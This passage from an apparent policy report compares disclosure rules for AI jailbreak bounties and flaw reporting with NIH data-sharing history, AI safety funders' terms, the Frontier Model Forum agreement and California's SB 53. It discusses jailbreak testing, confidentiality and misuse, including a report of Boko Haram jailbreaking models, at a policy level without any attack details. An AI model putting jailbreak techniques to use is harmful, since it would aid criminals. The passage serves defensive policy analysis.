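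Anthropic and OpenAI keep more freedom to disclose flaws they find in other people's software than they give outsiders who find flaws in theirs. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a goal of publishing details after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is out. The company's main bug bounty covers the same kind of flaw but gives outsiders no such timetable. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI generally will not take part in bug bounties, so it avoids their confidentiality terms.

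### Whether confidentiality protects the public

Confidentiality gives a company time to repair a flaw before criminals can copy the attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that this danger is real, citing a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons and planning attacks. Confidentiality can also protect private information that testers come across, such as someone's messages that they trick an agent into revealing. And a company may be more willing to let outsiders attack an unfinished system if it knows they will stay quiet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard that the company had not yet released.

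These reasons justify different restrictions. A company that needs time for repairs can require a delay of weeks or months. Testers can delete private information from what they publish and, to limit misuse, withhold the exact prompts and the model's harmful answers, permanently if necessary. None of this explains why a tester may not say, after the repair, that a jailbreak existed. The best defence of such a ban is that the same jailbreak may still work on other companies' models, so even a general description could help an attacker, but in that case those companies urgently need to know about it.

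A ban on discussing repaired flaws also makes it harder for customers and governments to judge a product. Companies rate the severity of each report themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. If three of 50 testers break a model's safeguards, the company can announce that 47 failed, while the three may not disclose that they succeeded. Confidentiality therefore benefits the company commercially even when safety is its main reason for requiring it.

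Strict agreements may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe skilled testers who refuse to sign, and others who post jailbreaks on social media, where criminals can use them immediately. Their evidence is mostly comments on an internet forum, so it is unclear how many reports companies lose. They propose that agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let testers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and let them tell governments and other affected developers. This would keep most of the safety benefits of the current agreements but make them much less useful for protecting a company's reputation.

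### One flaw in four companies' models

Suppose that on day 0 a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies, A, B, C and D. Company A runs a confidential bounty and can block the jailbreak in 20 days. The others would need 40 days once they knew about it. On day 60, a criminal discovers the same jailbreak independently.

| Day | The researcher reports only to A, under a confidentiality agreement | The researcher reports to all four companies |
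|---|---|---|
| 0 | A learns of the jailbreak | All four learn of it |
| 20 | A blocks it | A blocks it |
| 40 | B, C and D still do not know | B, C and D block it |
| 60 | The criminal can use it against B, C and D | The criminal can use it against nobody |
| 90 | The researcher may publish nothing without A's consent | The researcher publishes a general description |

The researcher in the first column has followed A's rules and earned a reward, but the customers of B, C and D are no safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the current agreements ambiguous about whether a researcher may warn other companies, but a researcher who could lose the reward or face a lawsuit has good reason to read them cautiously. Applying to each company's own programme would help only if all of them had one and accepted the researcher.

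Company A could pass on the warning itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share such information. How much they share is not public, and the researcher has no way to check whether B has received the warning. A also has a commercial reason to delay, because customers may prefer its model if a rival's turns out to be less safe.

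### A common system for reporting flaws

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a plan by 34 researchers to get a single flaw report to every affected company. On a standard form, testers would identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. For harmful outputs, they would also state how often the problem occurs, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A new coordination centre would send the report to everyone who needs it, decide how long to wait before publication and consider requests for more time. The researchers also ask companies to adopt safe harbours and to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

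Companies have since adopted parts of this plan, mostly on terms they set themselves. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports of some safety flaws, and under a November 2025 policy the company publishes entries in a public catalogue for security flaws that outsiders report (OpenAI, 2025). HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that the company and the researcher should agree on what counts as good faith, and that the company cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. New programmes get HackerOne's ordinary security safe harbour by default, but each company must choose to add the AI version. Anthropic's main bug bounty runs on HackerOne, but its terms in May still let Anthropic alone decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

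The shared reporting system exists only as a demonstration. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) surveyed 12 existing systems and found that they collected different information and did not pass reports to each other. A tester who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms. Their tool, FLARE-AI, replaces these forms with a single one with six required fields. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but when it launched in July only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. To reach the others, testers had to download the finished report and send it themselves.

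Companies would also need to agree on which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with partner companies, that runs from 0 to 4. The rating depends partly on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero on this factor, and one that is already public gets the full score. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but publishing a jailbreak can then raise its severity rating, which gives a company another argument for refusing consent.

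## Which funder policies made life scientists share more?

AI companies can limit what outsiders publish because the outsiders need access to their models. Research funders have similar power over scientists who need grants, and some have used it to increase sharing. The longest record comes from the life sciences in the United States, where NIH has introduced several sharing rules since the early 1990s. The rules differed in how soon scientists had to share, where they had to put their results, and what NIH could do if they refused.

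### Daily release of the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 without a clear rule on when its laboratories had to release their data. In 1992, NIH and the US Department of Energy gave the laboratories six months to put new genetic maps and sequences into public databases, and the rule met little resistance. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) explains that the six months allowed scientists to check their data, get some advantage from their own work and apply for patents.

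In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed much faster release of sequence data. They had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, and worm biologists had long shared unfinished data to avoid duplicating work and to find errors early. The attendees adopted their proposal, now known as the Bermuda Principles.

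The text of the Bermuda Principles is more cautious than the rule people often describe, that laboratories must release sequences within a day. The summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence* asks for release "as soon as possible" and adds that "in some centres" any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 DNA letters would go online automatically each day. Laboratories were to send finished sequences to the public databases immediately.

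Patents were one reason to release sequences quickly. In 1991, NIH itself had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments, although nobody knew what most of the genes did. The patent office rejected the applications and NIH gave up in 1994, but several companies were seeking similar patents. Early release made the sequences prior art, so such patents were harder to get. The drug company Merck also wanted to prevent them, because it feared that broad patents on poorly understood genes would hinder drug development. It paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and put the sequences in an open database within 48 hours. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

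Some leading scientists objected to daily release. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, supported open data and did not want to patent sequences, but said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams argued that nightly release might suit a few large centres but should not bind every laboratory. Sulston replied that the daily data were preliminary, and that people could ignore them and wait for the finished version.

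The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its sequencing grants in 1996. That April, NIH added a milder condition to its grants, requiring release "as rapidly as possible". Together the two funders paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so other countries had to accept the principles to take part. Germany, France and Japan made exceptions to their own data policies, and China could join in 1999 only because its funders agreed to daily release.

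Sequencing centres also had a direct interest in releasing data on time. Each centre registered the regions of the genome it planned to sequence, and from 1997 it could register only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. Centres faced pressure from other scientists too, which Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, described as "punishment by public humiliation".

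Even so, most centres did not manage daily release. In 1997 some released data only every three months because of technical problems, and similar problems continued in 1998. Three months was still half the time allowed under the 1992 rule, and much less than the usual wait for a journal article. Other scientists began using the data at once. Tom Maniatis of Harvard, for example, checked the new sequences every night for genes active in neurons.

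No similar project ran without the principles, so it is hard to say how much they sped up release. The internet had recently made daily release practical, and some laboratories were already speeding up. Two groups mapping the mouse and human genomes had just cut their delay from 90 days to 30. The principles probably had the most effect on laboratories that would otherwise have waited for publication. Scientists studied genes less while those genes were under Celera's contract terms, which suggests that free access was valuable in itself.

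### What the Bayh-Dole Act prevents funders from doing

Many of the scientists in Bermuda also wanted to keep raw DNA sequences free of patents, but NIH could not stop its grantees from patenting them, because the Bayh-Dole Act lets universities own what they invent with federal money. In 1996 Elke Jordan, deputy director of NIH's genome centre, told *Science* that neither NIH nor the Department of Energy could "legally restrict researchers or their institutions from applying for patents".

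The Bayh-Dole Act allows a funding agency to declare an area of research off-limits to patents if it finds "exceptional circumstances". *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* (So, Sampat and colleagues, 2008) explains that the agency has to present this decision to the Department of Commerce, which administers the Act, and that agencies have rarely used the exception. NIH never used it for the Human Genome Project.

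Agencies can also intervene after a university has obtained a patent, by using "march-in rights" to require the owner to license the invention to other companies. By 2008 no agency had done this, although several people had petitioned for it. According to So and colleagues, the procedure is to blame, because an owner can challenge the order in court and keep it from taking effect until the case ends, which may take years.

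NIH therefore relied mainly on persuasion. In its 1996 grant terms, it described raw human DNA sequence as unsuitable for patenting and said it would watch for patent applications on large blocks of it. The laboratories seem to have complied, even though several were searching for disease genes that might be worth patenting. Violators could have lost their funding, but Maxson Jones and colleagues say the principles themselves had little legal weight.

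Requiring early release achieved part of what a ban on patents would have. Once a sequence was online, nobody could obtain a European patent on it. An American laboratory still had a one-year grace period to file a US patent, but a sequence with no known function was difficult to patent in any case. The Bayh-Dole Act makes it hard for a US funder to decide who owns an invention, but gives it much more freedom over when scientists must release their data.

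### The agreements between NIH and DuPont

NIH had less control over patents that belonged to companies. By the 1990s DuPont controlled the patents on two widely used kinds of laboratory mouse. One was Harvard's cancer-prone mouse, which DuPont sold as the OncoMouse. The other came from DuPont's own Cre-lox technique, which lets scientists switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's licences required scientists to pay royalties on later discoveries and report their experimental progress every year.

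*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) describes how scientists obtained OncoMice and Cre-lox mice. Few institutions signed the OncoMouse licence. From 1992, the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, distributed OncoMice without one, so scientists could get them but risked a lawsuit. Cre-lox mice were much scarcer. No open repository supplied them, and scientists who had made one often expected co-authorship in return for sharing it. Other scientists could make their own, but that took at least 18 months.

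After years of complaints from scientists, NIH's director, Harold Varmus, negotiated better terms with DuPont for Cre-lox. Under NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), government scientists could use Cre-lox for non-commercial biomedical research at no cost, and DuPont had to offer the same terms to NIH-funded institutions. The agreement excluded work on plants, creating libraries of altered mouse stem cells, and anything for the direct benefit of a company. Government laboratories could give their mice to non-profit institutions under a material transfer agreement, but the recipients could not pass them on. According to Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, DuPont also allowed the Jackson Laboratory to breed and distribute Cre-lox mice.

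NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) set similar terms for the OncoMouse. Each non-profit institution needed its own written agreement with DuPont, and scientists could not use the mice to test compounds for commercial purposes.

DuPont gave up little of its commercial income. Companies still had to buy a licence, and NIH agreed to tell DuPont whenever a company asked for one of its mice. NIH also agreed to supply DuPont with reasonable quantities of any new mice or cells for research, free of charge. DuPont's remaining rights still obstructed some work between universities and companies. In The Vindicator's *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice*, a cancer researcher named Chodosh says he asked one of DuPont's competitors to let him test its approved cancer drug on his mice. The company refused because it did not want a patent dispute with DuPont.

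### How research changed once the mice were easier to get

The agreements gave economists an unusual chance to measure the effect of openness, because access to some mice went from restricted to open within a short period while access to others stayed open throughout.

Scientists usually announce a new laboratory mouse in a journal article, and later users cite that article. Murray and colleagues counted how many citations 2,223 such articles, published from 1992 to 1998, received each year up to 2006. The articles described 52 Cre-lox mice, 160 OncoMice and more than 2,400 mice that the agreements did not affect. Most of the unaffected mice were "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene. The University of Utah had patented the knock-out technique but never enforced the patent, and the Jackson Laboratory supplied the mice at roughly the cost of producing them.

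The calculation compares changes in the two groups. Suppose articles on both kinds of mice received 20 citations a year before the agreements. Afterwards, articles on the unaffected mice received 22, and articles on the DuPont mice received 26.6. The field grew by 10%, so the DuPont articles would have reached 22 anyway. The other 4.6 citations, an increase of 21%, are the estimated effect of the agreements. The actual analysis also adjusts for each article's age and its usual number of citations.

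Murray and colleagues found a 21% increase in citations. The increase was 15% in the first years after the agreements and 32% from 2004 to 2006, which suggests that scientists needed time to start new projects. The research also became more varied. Most of the additional citations came from papers that used the mouse in a new setting.

| What Murray and colleagues compared | Change in citations from papers where this was new for the mouse | Change in citations from papers where it was not new |
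|---|---|---|
| The authors' institutions | 20% increase | 14% increase |
| The keywords that describe the research | 25% increase | No clear change |
| The journal | 24% increase | No clear change |

The two agreements affected different kinds of research. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations in basic research journals rose by 78%, while citations in applied journals fell by 21%. After the OncoMouse agreement, citations rose by 56% in applied journals and did not clearly change in basic ones. Murray and colleagues attribute the difference to the obstacles scientists had faced before. Most could not get Cre-lox mice at all, so the agreement allowed them to begin basic work. They could already get OncoMice, but applied projects carried the greatest risk of a dispute with DuPont.

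The size of the effect depends on the version of the study. Philippe Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), give a larger increase of 30% overall, 47% for Cre-lox and 27% for the OncoMouse. They use a slightly different sample with only 28 articles on Cre-lox mice, so the Cre-lox figure could easily be too high or too low. Aghion also found no sign that citations to the DuPont mice were already growing faster than the rest before the agreements.

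The published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues' *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), again found more new researchers and more varied research. It also found that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, even though the usual argument for restrictive licences is that people will invent less if others can use their inventions cheaply.

Part of the increase may reflect more honest citation, since scientists no longer had a reason to hide their use of unlicensed mice. Murray and colleagues think it unlikely that so many scientists timed their citations so carefully. The increase continued to grow for years, which supports their view, because citations that scientists had been leaving out should have returned quickly.

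The study measures the effect of better access, not of abolishing patents. DuPont kept its patents, but the price, the paperwork, the claim on later discoveries and, for Cre-lox, the supply of mice all changed. The University of Utah also had a patent on the knock-out technique.

### The 1999 guidelines on research tools

NIH could not negotiate separately over every patented tool. According to NIH (1999), Varmus asked a working group in 1997 to examine the problems scientists had in sharing and using research materials. The resulting guidelines told universities to seek patents and grant exclusive licences only when an invention needed them to reach the market. They also urged grant recipients to share research tools with any biomedical researcher who asked.

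Opinions differ on how binding the guidelines were. So and colleagues treat them as mere encouragement, because the Bayh-Dole Act left NIH little power to enforce them. Reichman, Ano and Ferguson (2010), in *Research Tools Policies and Practices*, note that NIH issued them as grants policy, and that Congress later amended the Act to stress the balance the guidelines called for. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a university could break the guidelines without breaking the law but might not want to risk its relationship with its largest funder.

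The best evidence of an effect comes from a survey of 19 technology transfer offices by LeRoy Walters of Georgetown University and colleagues. Inside Higher Ed reports that all 19 generally kept the right to share DNA inventions for academic research, even when they licensed them exclusively to a company. Researchers widely regarded the guidelines as a condition of their grants, and Walters compared this to "a gentleman's agreement".

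The survey does not compare its results with the years before 1999, and universities had other reasons to keep the right to share. Each one needed tools from the others, so a university that refused to share could expect refusals in return. The right to share also does not guarantee sharing, and biologists surveyed in 2004 and 2005 still had trouble getting materials from each other. The guidelines probably improved licence terms more than the supply of materials.

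### Data-sharing plans and genome-wide studies

From 2003, NIH required a data-sharing plan from anyone applying for a grant of more than $500,000 a year. Reviewers saw the plan, so it could influence the decision on the grant, but they often ignored it. Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed 735 scientists who had recently reviewed federal grant applications. Of these, 27% said that a plan's quality had been important or very important in their reviews, 43% said somewhat important, and 30% said not at all.

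NIH was much more specific about genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease. Under a 2007 policy, scientists had to deposit the data in an NIH database called dbGaP. Others could use the data immediately, but for 12 months only the scientists who produced the data and their collaborators could publish results from it.

This arrangement addressed scientists' fear that a rival would publish first. It still gave other scientists access to the data, so they could spend those months learning it and preparing their own analyses.

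Of 124 geneticists who had recently worked on such a study, 75% said they had been required to deposit their data, and 96% of those said they had done so. The 12-month period of exclusive use was long enough for most of them, since 77% of those who deposited data submitted their first paper within it. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but NIH could easily use the database to check whether scientists had complied.

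NIH later abolished the exclusive period in a broader policy on genomic data, which took effect in 2015. Pham-Kanter and colleagues warned that this might make scientists slower to share, because they would personally lose more by depositing data early.

### What scientists said in 2013

The figures on reviewers and genome-wide studies come from a survey that Pham-Kanter and colleagues sent to 3,000 American life scientists in early 2013. Of those eligible, 41% (1,165) replied. The survey also asked how various policies had influenced the scientists' sharing with other academics.

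Respondents credited NIH's policies most often, with 65% overall and 75% of geneticists saying these had increased sharing. Between 31% and 34% said the same of other funders' policies. For journals' rules, 35% said they had increased sharing and 55% said they had made no difference. More respondents credited informal influences than journals, with 58% citing their advisers' example and 51% the customs of their field.

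Commercial rules discouraged sharing. Material transfer agreements had this effect according to 20% of respondents, and other technology transfer policies did according to 25%. Far more respondents (65%) credited NIH with increasing sharing, but this does not show that the funder had more influence than the university, because a scientist could give both answers. For example, NIH's rules might have led a scientist to share more data while the university's paperwork held up cell lines.

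Almost a quarter of the scientists (24%) said they sometimes or always sent data or materials without an agreement when they knew their university required one, and another 9% did not know the rules. Of those who broke the rules, 85% blamed the time an agreement took, 82% blamed the red tape, and 48% objected to the restrictions on principle.

Scientists who refused to share faced few consequences. Only 4% of respondents had ever complained to a funder, journal or professional association about a colleague who would not share. Somewhat more had responded informally, with 17% saying they had stopped working with such a colleague, 8% that they had delayed sharing in return, and 5% that they had refused to share their own data. Yet most scientists said they followed the sharing rules that applied to them. For instance, when a journal required them to put data in a public repository, 90% said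 they always complied.

Pham-Kanter and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that some of the compliance might be superficial. A scientist can satisfy a journal by uploading a badly labelled file that nobody else can use. Consistent with that suggestion, only about a third of respondents said data repositories had helped their own research, although 58% said online supplements to articles had.

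A more basic weakness is that the survey recorded opinions about policies rather than changes in behaviour. Scientists may credit NIH for sharing that would have increased anyway as online storage became cheaper. They may also have exaggerated their compliance, even in an anonymous survey. The large gap between NIH and other funders is more informative, because cheaper storage should have affected sharing equally, whoever the funder was. But NIH was the main funder of the departments in the sample, so many respondents may have had little experience of the others.

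Britain offers a rough comparison. *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* reports on interviews with 22 British biomedical researchers in 2013 and 2014. At the time, the national research councils required free access to published papers, but they only encouraged scientists to share data and materials and did not check whether they did. The researchers were unsure what to share and when, and did not use repositories widely, even though the interviewers had deliberately chosen people interested in open science.

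### NIH's policies of 2023 and 2025

NIH replaced its 2003 rule with the Data Management and Sharing Policy, which took effect in January 2023. The new policy dropped the $500,000 threshold, so any NIH-funded project that generates scientific data needs a plan. Under a new deadline, scientists should share their data by the time they publish the related paper or the grant ends, whichever comes first.

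The second part of that deadline, the end of the grant, could make a large difference to whether scientists share unfavourable results, because it applies even if they never publish a paper. The policy also covers data that no paper uses, which would include data from many failed experiments. Scientists can still justify limits on sharing for legal, ethical or technical reasons.

NIH also now has its own staff assess the plans, which avoids the problem of reviewers ignoring them. An approved plan becomes a condition of the grant, and NIH can take a breach into account when the same institution applies again. But the policy does not cover physical objects such as cell lines and mice.

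The newer public-access policy covers papers rather than data. It requires authors to make manuscripts accepted on or after 1 July 2025 free to read as soon as they are published. The previous policy allowed a delay of up to 12 months. The change helps readers without journal subscriptions, but it doesn't address results that scientists withhold before publication.

### Which features increased sharing

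The policies combined several features, so the effect of any one feature is hard to isolate. The table compares the four features that have specific evidence.

| Policy | Deadline | Place to deposit or obtain results | Exclusive use | Evidence of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda Principles | As soon as possible, ideally daily | Laboratory websites and public databases | None at first | Much faster release than the usual wait for publication, but no comparison group |
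| DuPont agreements | None | Jackson Laboratory | None | 21% to 30% more citations than expected |
| Research-tool guidelines | None | None specified | None | Accounts from 19 technology transfer offices |
| Genome-wide study rule | Deposit before publication | NIH's dbGaP database | 12 months | 96% of those who had to deposit data said they did |

A repository is the feature with the most consistent support. It lets a scientist share once instead of answering every request separately, and effort was the most common reason geneticists gave for refusing requests. It also means that a possible rival no longer decides who gets the material. But a repository is not always enough. The Jackson Laboratory was supplying OncoMice before 1999, and research with them still increased when the legal risk fell.

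Deadlines helped even when scientists missed them. Few laboratories met the target of releasing sequences daily, but the target made it obvious which ones were slow, and the limit on new claims gave those laboratories a reason to catch up. The research-tool guidelines had no deadline, so a university could agree to share and still take months to do it.

The evidence that a period of exclusive use increased sharing is weaker. It probably made the genome-wide study rule easier to accept, and most scientists used it to publish first, but the Bermuda Principles worked without a formal one. The genome laboratories still worried about losing credit, and between 1998 and 2003 the project repeatedly revised its guidance on how others could fairly publish with the data. Exclusive use may matter most to small groups, since a large sequencing centre can expect credit for the whole project even if someone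 else publishes first on a particular gene.

Both the Bermuda Principles and the DuPont agreements depended on funders' bargaining power. The two funders behind the Bermuda Principles paid for 90% of the sequencing, so they could set terms for everyone else. NIH could negotiate with DuPont for all of its grantees at once, while a single university would have had to negotiate alone. A funder that supports only a small part of a field cannot count on similar results, because scientists who dislike its terms can look for money elsewhere.

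Penalties seem to have mattered less than how much work a rule created. Scientists rarely faced penalties for failing to share data or for skipping a transfer agreement. Most still deposited their data, which was fairly easy, but many skipped the agreements, which could take months. They may also have been more willing to follow rules they agreed with. Even so, a funder that wants more sharing would probably gain more by paying for a good repository and the time it takes to prepare the data than by threatening to withdraw grants.

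## What do AI safety funders and laws require to be shared?

Funders of AI safety research can attach sharing rules to their grants, as NIH did for life scientists. Their rules range from compulsory open licences to strict secrecy, sometimes within one programme. These rules don't apply to research that AI companies fund themselves, although a private agreement among companies and two state laws cover small parts of it.

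### The Alignment Project

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. The funders include governments, charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They may use different grant agreements, so researchers in the same programme could have different rights to publish.

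The published agreement covers grants from DSIT, the government department that funds AISI. The recipient owns everything it produces, including inventions, but gives the government a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use the material in support of other projects. The government may copy, publish or sell the material and let others do the same. If a university patented a defence developed with such a grant, the government could license it to other projects, which reduces the risk of an anticommons.

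The licence lets the government publish results but does not require anyone to do so. The agreement sets no publication deadline and does not require open papers, code or data, though recipients can spend grant money on publishing.

The licence probably covers only the funded research, because one clause treats rights in unrelated work as the recipient's own background property. Taken literally, however, the licence covers all material the recipient produces during the funding period, which for a university would include thousands of unrelated projects. A university that hopes to license its other inventions exclusively would want this clarified before signing, but AISI says the agreement is typically not negotiable.

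The government may publicise details from grant applications and monthly reports, so a recipient who wants a European patent should file for it before describing the invention in either.

Applicants to AISI's Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish. AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that any restrictions will depend on the funder and the project, and that applicants should check with the funder before they release results. For-profit companies may receive venture capital instead of a grant, and AISI warns that these projects may face further limits on sharing commercial or sensitive information. An investor who owns part of a start-up has the same reasons as its founders to delay publication for a patent or protect a trade secret.

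Deciding case by case makes sense for hazardous information, especially because AISI accepts projects on new threats as well as defences. But the standard agreement has no clause on hazardous findings, so it sets no criteria for a restriction and no limit on how long one could last. A researcher who disagreed with a funder's decision would have little basis for challenging it.

AISI considers sharing when it selects projects. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI says that proposals should explain how researchers will share their findings or put them into practice. When an applicant asked how the programme would make its results accessible to the public, AISI pointed to this criterion and named no specific measures. NIH took a similar approach from 2003, requiring data-sharing plans, but many reviewers ignored them.

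### ARIA's open and closed research

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government agency that funds ambitious, high-risk research. Its usual terms encourage researchers to start companies. As ARIA (2024) explains, recipients own their inventions, and a university must give preference to the inventors when it licenses those inventions. ARIA also limits the royalties and shares the university can take from a start-up. A small royalty is due to ARIA if the invention goes to an organisation outside the UK. ARIA warns applicants not to put a patentable idea in a proposal before filing a patent application.

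ARIA set different terms for part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aimed to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. That part builds shared software for writing and checking the mathematical models behind those guarantees. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (February 2025), required recipients to publish software under two open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2, and everything else under a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit. Recipients could still obtain patents but had to promise not to enforce them against users.

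The Apache licence expressly lets people use the contributors' patents, but the MIT licence does not mention patents. Without the patent promise, someone who chose the MIT licence could have the right to copy the code but still face a patent claim for running it.

ARIA wanted ideas to spread quickly, but it also had a reason specific to safety. It hopes that many countries and companies will eventually use the software to check each other's claims about AI systems, and they are more likely to trust a tool they can inspect than one a competitor keeps secret.

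ARIA planned to treat the programme's machine-learning research very differently. In June 2025, another ARIA *Safeguarded AI* call offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation that would work in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights and "concrete algorithmic ideas". ARIA set no rule on intellectual property, but applicants had to explain how they would choose between patents and trade secrets, and when they would release inventions in the public interest. They also had to show how they would stop a spin-off company or an exclusive licence from diverting inventions from the organisation's mission.

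ARIA later cancelled this part in a "strategic pivot" described on its *Safeguarded AI* page, so the secure version never ran. The programme now focuses on AI-assisted cybersecurity. ARIA's call for that work has its own section on intellectual property, so applicants cannot assume that the open terms of February 2025 still apply.

### American funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the country's academic computer science. In 2023 it launched a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly paid for by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, universities can own the inventions they make with NSF grants. In its general grant policy, NSF expects researchers to share their data and supporting materials "at no more than incremental cost and within a reasonable time". It also requires them to submit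 a data management plan with each proposal and to deposit a copy of each accepted paper in a public repository.

The NSF's sharing rule sets no fixed deadline beyond a "reasonable time", so a university could argue that this includes the time needed to file a patent. NSF programmes can make exceptions, for example to protect the people studied or researchers' legitimate interests. The policy does not list dangerous results among the standard reasons for an exception, though a programme could presumably add them.

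Private foundations have more freedom, because the Bayh-Dole Act covers only federal money. They can require open licences or leave the decision to the grantee. The grant agreement determines who owns the results and when the grantee can publish them. A call for proposals may not include licensing terms, since its main purpose is to describe the research a foundation wants. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, for instance, sets out research areas, the reasons for funding them and how to apply.

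The same is true of Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and of the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum and several charities set up in 2023 with about $10 million. Schmidt Sciences also belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition, but DSIT's terms do not automatically apply to the projects Schmidt Sciences pays for. The AI Safety Fund's donors include AI companies, so its publication terms are especially important when a grantee tests a donor's model.

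The table compares the public funders' terms. The two ARIA columns describe the calls of February and June 2025.

| Term | Alignment Project, DSIT grants | ARIA, shared software | ARIA, secure research (cancelled) | NSF, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns inventions | Recipient, with a broad licence for the government | Recipient, who may not enforce patents against users | For the applicant to propose | Usually the university |
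| Papers | No open-access rule | Open licence | For the applicant to propose | Copy in a public repository |
| Code | No rule | Two open-source licences | For the applicant to propose | Sharing encouraged |
| Data | No rule | Open licence | For the applicant to propose | Researchers expected to share |
| Deadline for sharing results | None | None in the licence terms | None | "Reasonable time" for data |
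| Hazardous information | No specific clause; publication limits set case by case | No specific exception | Secure environment | No specific exception |

It is too early to tell whether these terms have increased sharing. The Alignment Project planned to choose its first projects in November 2025 and recommends projects of up to two years. ARIA has scheduled the shared software to be finished in August or September 2027. ARIA can then easily check whether the code is public, but that won't show whether the licence made a difference, because many academics publish their code anyway.

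A better evaluation, like the economists' study of DuPont's mice, would compare projects under open terms with similar projects under ordinary terms. It would measure how soon each project released its results and how often other people used them. It would also need a list of each project's planned tests, to detect any that went unreported.

### Why grant conditions do not reach company research

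A university that takes a grant agrees by contract to the funder's conditions, and the funder can stop paying if the university breaks them. A company that funds its own research has no such contract.

No AI safety funder has as much power over its field as the Human Genome Project's two main funders had over theirs. The leading AI companies employ many of the researchers, own the most capable models and provide some of the Alignment Project's grant money. If a funder insisted on terms a company disliked, the company could do the work itself.

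Grant conditions can also conflict with a company's testing terms. Suppose a university researcher whose grant requires open publication joins a confidential programme to test a company's model. The funder's rule does not release the researcher from the confidentiality agreement. To avoid the conflict, the funder would have to refuse to pay for work under such an agreement, or negotiate better publication terms with the company before the research began.

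### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its member companies had agreed to share certain safety information with each other. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three types of information:

- flaws that someone could exploit to compromise the safety or security of an advanced model
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
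- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

This is the only arrangement discussed here that directly concerns newly found attacks on companies' models. It could solve the problem that arises when a jailbreak works on several models but its finder may report it to only one company. It also lets companies exchange details that would be dangerous to publish.

However, the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member must pass on a warning, how quickly it must do so, or whether it may hold back a trade secret. A company that shares a good defence gives up an advantage over its closest competitors and may get nothing comparable in return. Without a penalty for withholding information or a way to detect it, members have a reason to share urgent threats that affect everyone but keep their best defences to themselves.

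American airlines share safety data under a similar arrangement, but the aviation regulator takes part in it, whereas the Forum's agreement is only between companies. The agreement also benefits only its members. When six companies privately share a finding about a flaw, a small developer whose model has the same flaw may never hear of it, and university researchers cannot test whether a proposed repair works.

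### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

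The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

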